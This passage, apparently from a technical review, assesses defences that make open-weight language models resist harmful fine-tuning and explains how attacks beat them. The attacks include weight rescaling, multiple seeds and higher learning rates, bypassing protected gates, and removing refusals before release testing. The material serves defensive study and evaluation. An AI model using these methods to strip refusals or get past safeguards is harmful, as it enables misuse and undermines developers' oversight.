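The limit theorem has two parts. The first shows that, under ordinary assumptions about the data and the network, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. The second shows that an attacker can rewrite those matrices again. If $M$ is the largest singular value in the defended model, the attacker can build a model with the same outputs, about $k$ times as large, in which no singular value exceeds

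$$M^{1/k}.$$

If the defender has raised $M$ to a million, the attacker can bring it down to 10 with a model six times as large. If the defender raises $M$ another thousandfold, to a billion, the attacker needs a model only nine times as large to reach 10.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, which has 360 million parameters, with SpecDef in every layer. At the strongest setting, $\alpha$ = 10 million, the attacker's rewritten model had 4.99 billion parameters. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which fits on many gaming graphics cards, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The paper describes this as a tenfold increase in size, but its parameter and memory figures imply a factor of about 5.7 over the defended model, which SpecDef had already made more than twice as large as the original. The rewritten model is about 14 times as large as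 the original. At that ratio, the 22-second attack on an 8-billion-parameter model in the previous section would take about five minutes of processor time.

The theorem establishes how much extra size is enough, so this amount is only an upper limit on what is needed. SpecDef doesn't hide its changes, and according to its paper, an attacker may be able to simplify them away. Sakamoto and colleagues make the stronger claim that an informed attacker can detect and reverse defences of this type with negligible effort.

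The formulas for convergence speed are more useful to the attacker than to the defender because they give a number of steps that suffices. Lowering $L$ therefore gives the attacker a better guarantee of success, as long as the solution hasn't moved further away, but raising it doesn't guarantee that the attack will fail.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that they have provably ruled out convergence-rate control as a route to security. Their theorem rules out relying on curvature alone, but they reject the other two levers based on earlier research rather than a proof. Their general claim is therefore a little too strong, although nothing suggests that either lever would work.

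They distinguish this adversarial "security regime" from a "safety regime", in which nobody is trying to break the defence, and suggest that SpecDef is useful in the second. It would stop the school from accidentally damaging refusals, but it would also stop the school from training its tutor, because it blocks fine-tuning on any data. In its present form, SpecDef suits only models that nobody is supposed to fine-tune.

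### Slowing only the harmful task

An obvious improvement would be to make the harmful task hard to learn and leave other tasks easy. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, define this exactly for a simple case. The released model is a linear feature extractor, a matrix $\theta$ that transforms the inputs. The attacker leaves it fixed and trains only a linear layer on top, which is called linear probing. With a squared loss, the Hessian for that layer is

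$$H = \theta^\top K\,\theta, \qquad K = X^\top X,$$

where $X$ contains the inputs. A model counts as immunized if the condition number is much larger for the harmful data than it would be without the extractor, no larger for the original task, and the model still performs well on that task.

Zheng, Bai and colleagues add one penalty that raises the harmful condition number and another that lowers the ordinary one. They prove that each penalty, used by itself with a suitable step size, moves its condition number in the right direction. This is a guarantee about the provider's training. For the attacker's training they rely on the standard result

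$$\|w_t - w_*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|w_0 - w_*\|^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the condition number. This too is an upper limit on the remaining distance. With a squared loss, the attacker can also solve for the last layer directly by linear algebra, without taking any gradient steps, unless the condition number is so large that rounding errors spoil the answer.

The paper also shows that immunization is impossible if the main directions of the harmful inputs coincide with those of the ordinary inputs, in the same order of importance. No extractor can then make one task hard and the other easy. This is a serious problem for refusals, because the fraudster's requests for letters look much like an honest customer's, and $K$ depends only on the requests. Zheng, Bai and colleagues also obtained good results with deep image networks, but their theory does not cover such networks.

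BECON, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, adds a second condition. It tries to place the released model on a plateau, where the gradient of the harmful loss is small, as well as raising the condition number. The theory behind it includes a bound in the direction a defender needs. Let $\Delta_t$ be how far the harmful loss still is above its minimum after $t$ steps. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the argument gives

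$$\Delta_{t+1} \ge \left(1-\frac1\kappa\right)\Delta_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

If the condition number is large and the gradient small, one step cannot achieve much.

The gradient $\nabla L(\theta_t)$ is evaluated at the weights the attacker has reached by step $t$, but the provider shapes the gradient near the released weights. Once training leaves the plateau, the bound may therefore guarantee nothing. The bound also assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped everywhere and that the attacker uses plain gradient descent on all the data at once.

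The experiments with Llama-2-7B follow this pattern. The harmful score is the share of answers that a moderation model flags as harmful.

| Attack on the BECON model | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| 5 passes over the harmful data | 1.0% |
| 10 passes | 3.4% |
| 20 passes | 27.5% |
| 50 passes | 50.2% |
| 100 passes | 52.5% |

In a separate sweep, increasing the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ similarly raised the score from 1.0% to 34.3%. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. They also say that it keeps resisting many of the stronger attacks, but by 100 passes its score was within about three points of the two rival defences' scores.

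BECON's main advantage over SpecDef is that honest customers can still train the model. With the defence, fine-tuned accuracy on school mathematics was 16.0%, against 18.2% without it, and accuracy on news classification was slightly higher. The defence did some general damage, including lowering accuracy on a set of science questions from 76.3% to 71.7%. Curvature seems to be the weaker half of the method. In a hosted test with 20% harmful data, enlarging the condition number alone reduced the harmful score only from 23.9% to 20.1%, while the plateau alone reduced it to 10.4% and the two together to 3.7%.

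Sakamoto and colleagues doubt that this kind of defence can go much further, because the provider has to use optimisation to find weights that resist optimisation. They tried to train a small digit-recognition network into a region of high curvature while preserving its outputs, using 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates. No run reached such a region, although simple rescaling shows that suitable weights exist. The result is suggestive, but the network had only two layers and the penalties were crude, so it doesn't show that better methods must fail.

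### Making every training run expensive

Their own method, DLR-Lock, increases the memory or computation each training step needs, without changing the loss. A model that is only answering questions can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. Training needs those results again to compute the gradients, so it has to store or recalculate them. DLR-Lock replaces each of the model's feed-forward blocks with a stack of about 140 to 150 very thin layers. The stack imitates the original block with roughly the same number of parameters, but produces far more intermediate results that training must store or recalculate.

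Sakamoto and colleagues prove that the resources needed for fine-tuning grow at least in proportion to $d/r$, where $d$ is the width of the model and $r$ is the width of the thin layers. The proof assumes that the attacker stores every intermediate result and needs as much data as before. Gradient checkpointing, a common technique, breaks the first assumption by recalculating some of these results to save memory, so the theorem doesn't cover even ordinary, well-run training.

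The measured effect on Qwen3-0.6B is more informative. The unlocked model reached the locked model's best loss with 4.8 times fewer tokens, and each token also cost the locked model a third more computation because of the recalculation. Together these make the attack

$$4.8 \times \tfrac43 = 6.4$$

times as expensive. Measured in GPU-hours with unoptimised code, the factor was 109, which Sakamoto and colleagues say overstates the real cost. If the same factors held for the 22-second attack, it would take between about two and forty minutes. The locked model never reached the unlocked model's best loss at any learning rate tried, so the defence may work better against attackers with ambitious goals. Removing refusals is not an ambitious goal, though, and the experiment measured how well the models learned a body of encyclopedia text.

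An attacker can also convert the thin layers back into ordinary ones. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this takes about as much compute as locking the model did. That is a significant obstacle for one person, but if that person shares the converted model, nobody else has to repeat the work. Locking also reduced the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 40.3% to 36.8%, although longer training might recover some of this. Fine-tuning the locked model takes the same extra compute for honest customers as for attackers.

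### Keeping part of the model out of reach

All the defences so far assume the attacker has every weight. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider a release in which the provider protects a small component and opens the rest. Their component is a gate after the last main layer. It leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but during training it blocks the gradient for any example that produces an internal state similar to those of stored harmful examples.

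For a blocked example, the layers below the gate receive a gradient of exactly zero. If the gate blocks all the attacker's examples, those layers learn nothing from them, however long training continues. After fine-tuning on harmful data from BeaverTails, an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B complied with 78% of harmful requests, while the gated model stayed at its original 3.5%. Attack success also stayed at its starting level in the five other combinations of model and dataset.

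But the attack used only examples that the provider had already used to build or calibrate the gate, so the outcome was close to guaranteed. The attack also trained only the last five layers below the gate, not the output layer above it. Huang and colleagues report that if some harmful examples fall outside the protected region, large enough updates can break the defence. Setting the gate strictly enough to block all the BeaverTails examples also blocked 21% of the safe examples on one model and 31% on the other, so honest customers would lose some of their training data.

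The larger assumption is that deleting, bypassing, replacing or independently retraining the gate takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, so the threat model excludes attackers who do this. Huang and colleagues suggest merging the gate with neighbouring computations to make this true, but they discuss the idea only in theory. Someone who runs the model on their own computer normally controls the code that computes the gradients. Until the provider can show that removing the gate takes far more resources, the experiment shows only what the gate does when the attacker leaves it in place.

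Cryptography could supply the missing protection if a provider encrypted some of the weights and kept the key inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read. *LoREnc* (2026) uses this arrangement for models on personal devices. It is designed to provide practical resistance to weight reconstruction, not formal cryptographic security, and it excludes stolen keys and physical attacks on the hardware. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the key is a subset of the model's weights. Authorised users can fine-tune that subset, and without it the model's accuracy is close to random. The analysis does not cover attackers who exploit knowledge of how the provider chose the subset, and the method has not yet been extended to large language models.

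Both systems control who can use a model, but not what an authorised user does with it. The fraudster might obtain a key. To prevent misuse by key holders, the hardware would have to let them run the model without letting them retrain it, or allow only approved training. Rosati and colleagues mention two tools that might eventually help. Hardware attestation lets a processor prove which software it is running, and functional encryption lets someone compute one permitted function of encrypted data without learning anything else about it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls encrypted parameters and keys held on graphics processors promising, but notes that nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model.

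### What a stronger guarantee has to state

The clearest definition of what is missing comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Let $\tau(\theta; A)$ be the number of updates that training procedure $A$ needs to bring the expected harmful loss of released weights $\theta$ down to a chosen level. For a family $\mathfrak A$ of procedures, a guarantee is a number $B$ with

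$$B \le \inf_{A \in \mathfrak A} \tau(\theta; A).$$

An attack-relative guarantee covers a single fine-tuning procedure. A robust guarantee has to hold for every procedure in a larger family, including the fastest. To guarantee that an attack requires at least a given amount of compute, the provider must also count any work the attacker does before training begins.

That preparatory work matters because the same model can be written with many different weights. In the two-weight example, $a = b = 1$ and $a = 1{,}000$, $b = 1/1{,}000$ give identical outputs. Multiplying $a$ by $\alpha$ and dividing $b$ by $\alpha$ changes gradient descent in the same way as dividing the learning rate for $a$ by $\alpha^2$ and multiplying the one for $b$ by $\alpha^2$. So if a guarantee is based on a property that this rescaling doesn't change, the number of steps it guarantees can't exceed the number needed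 by the version of the model that trains fastest.

The information a model contains about a harmful task is one such property. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues construct a model whose released outputs contain no information about the right answers, but which learns the task in one gradient step. Setting the last layer to produce a constant is enough to hide all the information, even when the useful features remain in the layers below.

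They then applied the idea to the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which had never read most of the dangerous biology. The attack trained on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 updates. Rescaling some of the attention weights, which left the outputs the same and needed no training, gave these averages over three runs:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
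| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

In the last row, an unfiltered model looks about as resistant as a filtered one after a trivial change. This shows that a difference in training speed between two models is weak evidence about what knowledge they contain. It does not establish the stronger conclusion of Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, that the published resistance of the filtered model is simply an artefact of how its weights are written. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, though with only three runs this could be chance. A fair comparison would also rescale the unfiltered model to learn as fast as possible. The attack used test questions, whereas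 O'Brien and colleagues had trained on scientific papers.

A provider could rely on a guarantee only if it covered every training procedure the attacker is allowed to use, set a proven minimum on the resources an attack needs, still held after the attacker rewrote the model, and left the model useful. The approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | Training procedures covered | Minimum cost proved | Survives rewriting | Preserved use |
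|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDef | Tested with several optimisers | No, and the limit theorem caps the attacker's cost | No | Outputs unchanged, but no fine-tuning |
| Condition numbers | Gradient descent on a linear last layer | No | No, in the linear case | Yes, if harmful and ordinary inputs differ enough |
| BECON | Plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss | Only in terms of gradients the provider does not control | Not tested | Mostly |
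| DLR-Lock | Naive fine-tuning in the proof, several adaptive attacks in tests | Only for naive fine-tuning | Known conversion costs about as much as locking | Some loss, and fine-tuning costs everyone more |
| Protected gate | Training that leaves the gate in place | No, since the cost of removing the gate is assumed | Excluded by assumption | Outputs unchanged, but some safe data blocked |
| Encrypted weights | Potentially all, while the key and hardware hold | Not yet | Potentially | Only for authorised users |

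None of the approaches that release all the weights proves that every attack needs some minimum amount of computation. Such a proof would have to rule out every computation below that minimum that turns the released weights into a harmful model, including ones that look nothing like fine-tuning. Cryptographers usually avoid having to prove something this broad by proving a conditional result, for example that anyone who breaks a system could also solve a mathematical problem believed to be hard. A defence for open weights could aim for a similar result, but none of these papers contains one. Encryption could provide a conditional guarantee of this kind for the weights it hides, but only until an attacker obtained a working copy of the decrypted model.

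## Measure resistance as the attack continues

Without a proof of how long a safeguard in the weights lasts, a provider can only find out by attacking it. A single attack is weak evidence because the result depends on the attack's settings, when the tester stops, and partly on luck.

### The procedure

The tester attacks two models in the same way: the defended model and the same model without the defence. Without this comparison, a failed attack could mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. The tester stops each run at many checkpoints to measure harmfulness and general capability together, and repeats it with a range of learning rates and several random seeds. (The seed determines random choices such as the order of the examples.)

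Let $H(t, \eta, s)$ be the model's harmfulness after $t$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and seed $s$, and $C(t, \eta, s)$ its capability. An attacker with a budget of $B$ steps can keep the best checkpoint of the best run, so the tester should plot

$$W(B) = \max\{H(t,\eta,s) : t \le B,\; C(t,\eta,s) \ge c\},$$

where $c$ is the lowest capability at which the model is still useful to the attacker. If the undefended model reaches a harmfulness of 0.4 after 50 steps and the defended one after 400, the defence has made the attack eight times as long. An average over seeds would hide this if only one seed in five succeeded by step 400.

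The test should continue until the curve settles, but the curve can flatten temporarily. The plateau defence of Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, held for ten passes over the data but not for twenty. It is safer to stop when the defended model has become as harmful as the undefended one, or when the attack takes more resources than getting a harmful model some other way.

### Five seeds and a different trainer

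Two defences that had looked very strong did much worse when other researchers repeated the tests. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards*, the 2024 paper that introduced TAR, presented it as the first method to withstand the paper's red-teaming and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. RepNoise trains a model to push its internal states on harmful requests towards random noise. In the original tests, models trained this way still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

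*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) reran the attack on RepNoise with the original model, code and settings. The only change was to shuffle the examples with five different seeds, where the original code had kept their order fixed. At two learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs was almost as harmful as undefended Llama-2. The published result was within the range of the five runs, so it was accurate but happened to be favourable.

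A re-evaluation of TAR repeated three of the original attacks. Two had originally failed completely, and the third had reached about 45% on the biology test WMDP-Bio. With five random seeds per attack, the best run of each passed 60%, close to the score of the undefended model. An attack that works in one run out of five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

*Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, reports in an appendix that the defence held for three passes over the data with one seed but failed within one pass with another, at the same learning rate. Two years later, Nguyen and colleagues ran the same attack on RepNoise with three seeds and got harmful scores between 9.6% and 46.2%. Their own defence looked much worse than RepNoise on the first seed, but the average scores of the two defences were within a percentage point of each other.

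Qi and colleagues also replaced the custom training code with a widely used public trainer. The attacks became more reliable, and RepNoise gave no visible protection. TAR had worked partly by causing very large gradients in the first few steps, which ruined the attacker's training run. Starting with a lower learning rate avoided most of this.

They also found damage the original tests had missed. TAR reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 74.4% to 4.8%. On one set of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, possibly because the training against biological knowledge made the model forget to refuse. A defence against later fine-tuning can therefore itself cause catastrophic forgetting.

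Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

### Four templates for a defence

Zloczower and colleagues found that each of the fifteen defences they examined builds on one or two of four loss templates. All four start from an ordinary alignment loss $L_{\text{align}}$, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers others well. In the formulas, $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks and $L_h$ is the loss on harmful answers, which falls as the model learns to give them.

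Six of the defences protect against a **bounded perturbation**. They minimise

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta),$$

so that the model still refuses after any change $\delta$ from a limited set $\Delta$. The changes can be to the weights or to the model's internal states. Suppose $\Delta$ contains every weight change of length up to 1, and the defence protects against all of them. If each attack step moves the weights by at most 0.01, the attacker needs more than 100 steps. This would be a real minimum, but larger steps reduce it. The provider also cannot extend the protected region indefinitely, because it would eventually include the weights of a harmful model. In practice the defences only approximate the maximum, so they don't guarantee even the 100 steps.

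RepNoise is an example of **removing harmful information**. Its template is

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_h).$$

The second term makes harmful answers less likely, and the third removes useful structure from the internal states that the harmful examples $D_h$ produce. This assumes that the attacker needs the removed structure, but further training can build new structure or reuse structure that the model keeps for ordinary tasks. For example, a model that can write a persuasive business letter already has most of the abilities a fraudster needs.

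A **simulated attack** is the basis of TAR, Booster and several others:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_h).$$

The defender trains a copy of the model on harmful data and uses $R$ to penalise unwanted properties of the result $\theta'$. Booster simulates one step of fixed length $\epsilon$ and penalises the fall in harmful loss, which is approximately $\epsilon\|\nabla L_h\|$. This flattens the harmful loss around the released weights. TAR simulates a longer attack. CTRAP simulates one harmful step and trains the resulting model to output an error token in ordinary conversation, so that an attack ruins the model. All three assume that the real attack will resemble the simulation in its length, data and settings.

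The remaining template **couples harm to lost capability**:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta; D_h, D_c),$$

where $D_c$ contains ordinary examples. SEAM makes the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses point in opposite directions. A harmful training step of size $\eta$ changes the ordinary loss by about $-\eta\,\nabla L_h^\top \nabla L_c$, which is then positive, so general ability declines. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, in the hope that undoing this will damage its ability to follow instructions. Both assume that the attacker doesn't repair the damage, for example by rehearsing ordinary conversations.

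The templates overlap, since a one-step simulated attack is also a bounded perturbation. They also don't prove that protection ends where the defender's simulation did. A model trained against 50 steps might happen to resist 5,000, so resistance to longer attacks has to be tested.

### Seventy-two attacks

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. Vaccine, VAA and an adapted unlearning method use bounded perturbations, Booster and CTRAP use simulated attacks, and SDD uses coupling. They tested no defence that removes harmful information.

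Each run trained a small adapter on 9,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, for three passes (3,375 steps) at one of three learning rates. There were 72 defended runs and 12 undefended ones. At each of 21 checkpoints, the model answered 1,000 new harmful requests, and a grader model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was to the person asking. Capability was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

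Across the 72 defended runs, harmfulness increased by between 0.022 and 0.520, with an average increase of 0.372. In most runs, it rose during the first pass, over about the same range of training tokens as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

The Llama-3.1 result is stronger evidence against the defences than the count of 72. That count includes a rise in harmfulness of 0.022 as a failure, although a defence can be useful even if harmfulness rises a little. On Llama-3.1, three passes removed practically all the benefit. This training would take about 20 minutes on one H100 at pretraining speed, even if every example had the maximum length of 512 tokens.

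Other runs at the highest learning rate were less uniform:

| Model and defence | Harmfulness | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

VAA resisted the attack on Zephyr at all three learning rates, but the defended model was already much less capable than ordinary Zephyr, which scored 0.664 before any attack. On Qwen3, the attack on VAA left a model that did about as well as guessing, so it would be of little use to an attacker. Unlike VAA, CTRAP was designed to ruin the model, yet Zephyr kept most of its capability and became very harmful after the attack. On Llama-2, the attack on Vaccine raised capability, perhaps by repairing damage from the defence.

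Each run used a single seed, which is a weakness given what happened with RepNoise and TAR. Luck is unlikely to explain 72 increases, but it could affect comparisons between individual defences. The early checkpoints also can't show the fewest steps an attacker needs, because the learning rate rose from zero over the first 337 steps and an attacker planning a short run would raise it sooner. To find the minimum, a tester has to run separate attacks of different lengths, each with a learning-rate schedule suited to its length.

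Zloczower and colleagues mainly varied the length of the attack. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the strongest attack settings, running 40 trials for most combinations of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, by no more than 10%. All 21 models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B, had a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74.

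Tests of Booster show that a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. When the attack used at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data, a carefully tuned Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher with every version of the two tuned defences.

The limit on lost capability was also necessary. Without it, the search on Qwen3-8B favoured a model whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had dropped from 59% to 18%. But a limit relative to the defended model's starting score can miss capability that the defence itself removed. TAR lowered worst-case harmfulness on Llama-3-8B by 0.12, but had already cut the MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before the attack. A tester should therefore use the same minimum capability for the defended and undefended models, and report how much capability the defence removed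 before any attack.

### Simulating longer attacks

If a defence fails because its simulated attack was too short, the provider could simulate a longer one. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does this with a method called PATCHER. It trains a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total weight change $\delta$. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps on the loss

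$$\alpha L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{safe}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the loss on safe answers and $\alpha = 0.5$. The model thus learns to give safe answers both with and without the harmful change. PATCHER repeats the cycle 15 times. Reusing each $\delta$ makes long simulations affordable, and the whole process takes 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

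Longer simulations helped up to a point. Simulating 50 steps gave little protection, and results improved quickly up to 300 steps, after which the gains diminished. The theory behind PATCHER helps explain why length alone is not enough. Let $\sigma$ be the relative error in the gradient that the defender uses. For a small learning rate $\eta$, leaving out higher-order terms,

$$\sigma \le \eta M_- T_{\text{test}} + \eta M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}),$$

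where $T_{\text{train}}$ is the length of the simulated attack, $T_{\text{test}}$ the length of the real one, and $M_-$, $M_+$ and $G$ are constants that depend on the losses. The bound is useful only below 1.

Suppose $\eta M_-$ and $\eta M_+ G$ are both 0.001. Against a 300-step attack, lengthening the simulation from 50 to 300 steps lowers the bound from 0.55 to 0.3. Against a 3,000-step attack, the bound is 5.7 with a 300-step simulation and 3 with a 3,000-step simulation. The bound therefore gives no assurance against a long attack, even if the defender guesses its length correctly. But a large bound doesn't show that the defence fails, and in the experiments PATCHER kept its advantage as the number of attack steps grew.

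In the main test, the attack fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. The table gives average attack success on three sets of harmful requests, including for attacks chosen to test PATCHER's weaknesses.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful data from a different source | 57.5% | 48.1% |
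| Higher learning rate | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| Different optimiser | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Preference training (DPO), then ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 44.6% |

PATCHER did better in every row, but most of its advantage disappeared when the attack differed from the simulated one. It still clearly improved on older defences. In the main test, attack success was 54.9% with Booster, 64.3% with Vaccine and 88.1% with TAR, all higher than with ordinary safety training.

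The size of the improvement also depends on the grader. The figures in the table are based on grades from one model, Qwen3-Max. When four other models graded the main test, PATCHER still came first, but its lead over ordinary safety training shrank from 30 percentage points to between 3 and 6. A provider should use more than one grader and check some answers by hand.

### Defences that fail on benign data

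A defence can also make ordinary fine-tuning more dangerous. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares several defences on data with no harmful examples. These are the attack success rates after fine-tuning:

| Method | Medical data | Financial data |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14% | 81% |
| EWC | 9.5% | 78.5% |
| RepNoise | 10.0% | 88.5% |
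| SAP | 21.5% | 73.5% |
| Vaccine | 99% | 94% |

SAP relies on a probe trained to recognise harmful examples. The probe never activates on benign data, so the changes SAP makes have no useful direction. Vaccine perturbs the model's internal states along the task gradient, which apparently pushes them towards harmful behaviour when there are no harmful examples.

This explanation suggests that Vaccine ran during fine-tuning on the customer's data. Zloczower and colleagues describe and test Vaccine as safety training before release, so the 99% may not apply to a released model. But Vaccine also did worse than ordinary safety training in the PATCHER comparison, where it ran before the attack.

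The method in *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* kept attack success at 4.0% after fine-tuning on medical data and 2.0% after fine-tuning on financial data, compared with 4.5% before. It penalises departures from a frozen copy of the safe model, so it works only if the provider runs the training. A provider who releases the weights should still include ordinary datasets in the tests, since many people who download a model will fine-tune it without harmful intent.

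### What developers test before a release

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it removed the model's refusals and measured what the model could then do, rather than measuring how long the refusals would last. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests, which assumed a skilled attacker with good training infrastructure, relevant data and a compute budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

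Further reinforcement learning brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without lowering general capability. The team then trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused. It scored below OpenAI's o3 on most internal tests and about the same on average on external ones. On some biology tests, it scored slightly higher than the best open models of the time.

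The cybersecurity training made little difference. The model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints, mostly because of general problems such as poor time management and trouble using tools.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They give no evidence that its refusals were durable, and the decision didn't depend on durability. Such results seem a better basis for releasing open weights than a claim about resistance, because they address whether the release would be acceptable if the safeguard failed completely.

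The estimate could still be too low. Wallace and colleagues note that their training sets were small and their tools simple. But they did not give the competing open models the same malicious training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also warn that successive releases could each add a little risk and together add a lot.

Such tests seem to be rare. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open models tested them comprehensively with the safeguards removed. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

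They know of no outside test in which a defence lasted more than several hundred steps, although papers that introduce defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. The outside tests mainly use fine-tuning, but attackers can also prune a model, merge it with another or compress its weights.

A provider who tests a hosted model too gently can withdraw it when a better attack appears. But OpenAI has no reliable way to recall downloaded copies of the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month in August 2026. A test before an open release therefore has to leave a margin for attacks that nobody has tried yet.
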